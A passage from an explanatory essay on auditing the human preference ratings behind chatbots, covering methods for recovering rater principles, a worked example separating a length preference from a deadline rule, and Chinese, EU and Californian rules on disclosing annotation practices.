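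The result reflects the topics of the conversations at least as much as what raters wanted. People mostly ask chatbots for information, so most answers will express the value of knowledge whichever answer the rater picks. If 60% of the chosen answers and 60% of the rejected ones express it, the choices show no preference for it. The method also can't find a value that is missing from the list.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) needs no list. It reverses Anthropic's method of giving an AI grader written principles and asks which principles would have produced the choices already in the data:

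1. A language model reads pairs of answers with the human choice marked, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "choose the answer that gives a deadline".
2. The program groups principles that mean nearly the same thing and keeps one from each group.
3. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the program counts how often it predicts the human choice.
4. The best predictors become a short constitution. An AI grader then tries to reproduce the original choices from the constitution.

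On artificial data built from known rules, the method recovered principles that let the grader reproduce most of the choices. On real preferences, the constitutions helped most when the choices went against those the grader would have made without one. An audit therefore needs to compare the grader's results with and without the constitution. If the grader matches 70% of the choices without it and 72% with it, the principles explain very little. Findeis and colleagues also warn that quite different constitutions can predict the same data equally well, so a recovered principle is a hypothesis about the raters and not a copy of their instructions.

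Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for features that nobody had proposed in advance. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then subtracted one list from the other for each pair of answers. To find differences that recur across the data, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds its input from a few active features at a time. They used a language model to describe each feature in words and a statistical model to estimate how strongly each feature predicted raters' choices.

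Across seven datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of what a conventional reward model could predict. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while the raters in Anthropic's dataset marked them down. Visitors to LMArena, a site where the public votes between chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. Reversing the labels on the harmful examples and training on the result improved safety by 37% with no loss of general performance.

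That experiment is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the feature affected the trained model. For most features, the method shows only a correlation with raters' choices. A language model also writes the feature descriptions, and they may oversimplify. A feature described as "gives legal detail" might actually track long sentences.

### Comparing recovered principles with the guideline

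Suppose an auditor obtains 1,000 preferences about housing questions, along with the official guidelines. Two of the rules are "don't reward length for its own sake" and "don't state a legal deadline unless you know the country". The auditor runs one of these methods and recovers two principles:

- "Choose the longer answer" predicts 63% of the choices.
- "Choose the answer that states a deadline" predicts 60% of the choices in the 120 pairs where the country is unknown and only one answer gives a deadline.

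Both seem to contradict the guidelines, and the second looks like a clear breach. Before reporting it, the auditor splits the 120 pairs by length.

| | Pairs | Raters chose the answer with the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| That answer was longer | 80 | 60 (75%) |
| That answer was shorter | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| Total | 120 | 72 (60%) |

Raters mostly chose the longer answer. If the answer with the deadline had been longer in exactly half of the pairs, they would have chosen it about 52.5% of the time (the average of 75% when it was longer and 30% when it was shorter), which is close to even. They didn't penalise unsupported deadlines or particularly favour them. The auditor should report that raters appear to have ignored the deadline rule, and that the preference for length needs explaining first.

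The split showed that part of the mismatch came from the choice of material, because the model that wrote the answers tended to put deadlines in its longer ones. Prompts can have the same effect. If every user had named a country, the data couldn't have shown whether raters followed the rule. Movva and colleagues similarly distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express.

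The guidelines could also be responsible. Another page may tell raters to reward complete answers, and longer emails are often more complete. Or the company may have added the deadline rule in June, after raters had judged most of the pairs. With the revision history, an auditor could check when the rule was added in minutes.

If the material and the guidelines are both sound, the raters are the most likely cause of a preference for longer answers, and the auditor could check individual ratings to see whether all of them favour length or only a few do. The auditor could then edit some pairs so that both answers are the same length, and ask the same raters to judge them again. Even ratings that match the guidelines perfectly wouldn't prove that the raters followed them, because raters might prefer accurate answers without having read the guidelines.

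### What the law requires

China regulates rating work most directly. Article 8 of its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, requires companies that label data while developing a generative model to write clear, specific and workable annotation rules, train their annotators, assess the quality of the annotations and check samples for accuracy. Article 19 requires companies to explain their annotation rules and the source and scale of their training data to regulators during inspections.

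A recommended Chinese national standard on the security of annotation for generative AI, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect in November 2025. It covers annotation platforms, rules, staff and the checking of results. Under an earlier document from the same standards committee, TC260-003 of February 2024, for example, the same person shouldn't both label and review within one task, and at least one reviewer must approve every label that concerns safety. For other labels, people check a sample from each batch.

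These rules give inspectors a lot to read, but the public sees none of it. They also don't require independent ratings of the same item, so a company could comply without learning how often its annotators disagree. Article 4 of the 2023 measures requires services to uphold "core socialist values". Inspectors can check that annotators apply the approved position on a disputed question, but the measures give them no reason to ask whether that position is fair.

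Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the EU asks for much less about raters. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says the summary covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. Companies that don't comply risk a fine of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

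Open Future's *AIA transparency template blueprint v.2.0* (2024), a proposal from a European think tank, had fields for the annotation method, the criteria for recruiting crowdworkers, their task, and the measures used to make their labels reliable. The version the Commission adopted instead puts human-made data and manual labels in a category for "other" sources, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open data portal.

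OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) shows how little that category can contain. OpenAI wrote only two sentences for it, stating that the company and its vendors create data to improve its models on many tasks, and that experienced professionals helped create data representing "real-world knowledge work". The seven-page summary doesn't mention preference ratings, guidelines, the number of professionals or their fields. OpenAI dated the summary 30 July 2026, more than seven months after it released the model in the EU and three days before enforcement began.

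Other companies' summaries vary widely in quality. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a Dublin-based project of the AI Accountability Lab, found 80 summaries. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none that it could find. The project grades the summaries with a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

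| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias's Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The grades cover the whole summary, most of which concerns websites, licensed material and user data, so a company could earn an A+ without revealing any of its rater guidelines. The summary has this focus because the law's main purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. Copyright holders don't need to know which answers raters preferred to enforce a copyright. But the European Commission also lists scientific research as a purpose, including letting academics evaluate a model's limitations, and the preferences matter a great deal for that.

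European regulators can ask for more than the public sees. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep technical documentation on how they trained a model and to give the AI Office a copy on request. The documentation must include the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. Rater guidelines would help to explain the second, although the Act doesn't mention them. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, the documentation must also describe labelling procedures where relevant.

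No U.S. federal law gives the public a right to see how raters judge chatbots. The 2025 order on political neutrality lets vendors show compliance through other documents. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data, including data used for fine-tuning. For labelled data, the summary must describe the types of labels. A developer could arguably meet that requirement by writing "human preference rankings", without disclosing what the raters had been told to prefer.

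### Why companies keep this secret

Anthropic told the Transparency Index that details of its human-generated data are proprietary, and that it withholds them to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property. The European Commission accepts a version of this argument, and its template is designed to protect commercially sensitive information about "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models".

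The argument for secrecy is strongest for the ratings, because a rival that downloaded a million expert comparisons could train on them without paying the experts. It is weaker for the guidelines, since a rival would still have to hire people to apply them, and weaker again for agreement figures, which nobody can train a model on. Some secrecy also comes from the suppliers' contract terms that Lambert describes, although a large customer could negotiate different ones.

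Publishing guidelines could also help people game them. Someone trying to extract dangerous instructions from a chatbot would benefit from knowing exactly what reviewers allow, and a rater who knew the hidden test items could pass them without doing the rest of their work carefully. These are good reasons to withhold the test items and the most detailed rules on weapons or fraud, but not rules about emojis or political balance.

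Google's search engine offers a precedent for publishing rater instructions. Google has published the guidelines for its search quality raters since 2015, even though an industry makes money by pushing websites up its rankings. The document runs well over 100 pages and includes a log of changes. The comparison isn't exact, because those ratings evaluate the search engine and don't directly set a page's rank, whereas a chatbot learns from its raters' choices. Still, the risk of gaming hasn't stopped Google from publishing detailed instructions.

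Raters' safety is a more serious concern. Someone who marks down answers on abortion or Gaza could face harassment if their name came out, and removing names may not be enough. Describing a rater as a female Icelandic cardiologist would probably identify her. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would share demographic information only in a way that respected privacy rules and norms. The risk of identification is a reason to publish broad categories and leave out small groups, which would still allow a table of reviewers' continents and professions.

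If some guidelines or individual ratings are too sensitive to publish, a company could let an independent auditor examine them under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusions. The auditor would have to choose which ratings to examine, because a company that picked the sample could leave out the topics its raters disagreed on most.
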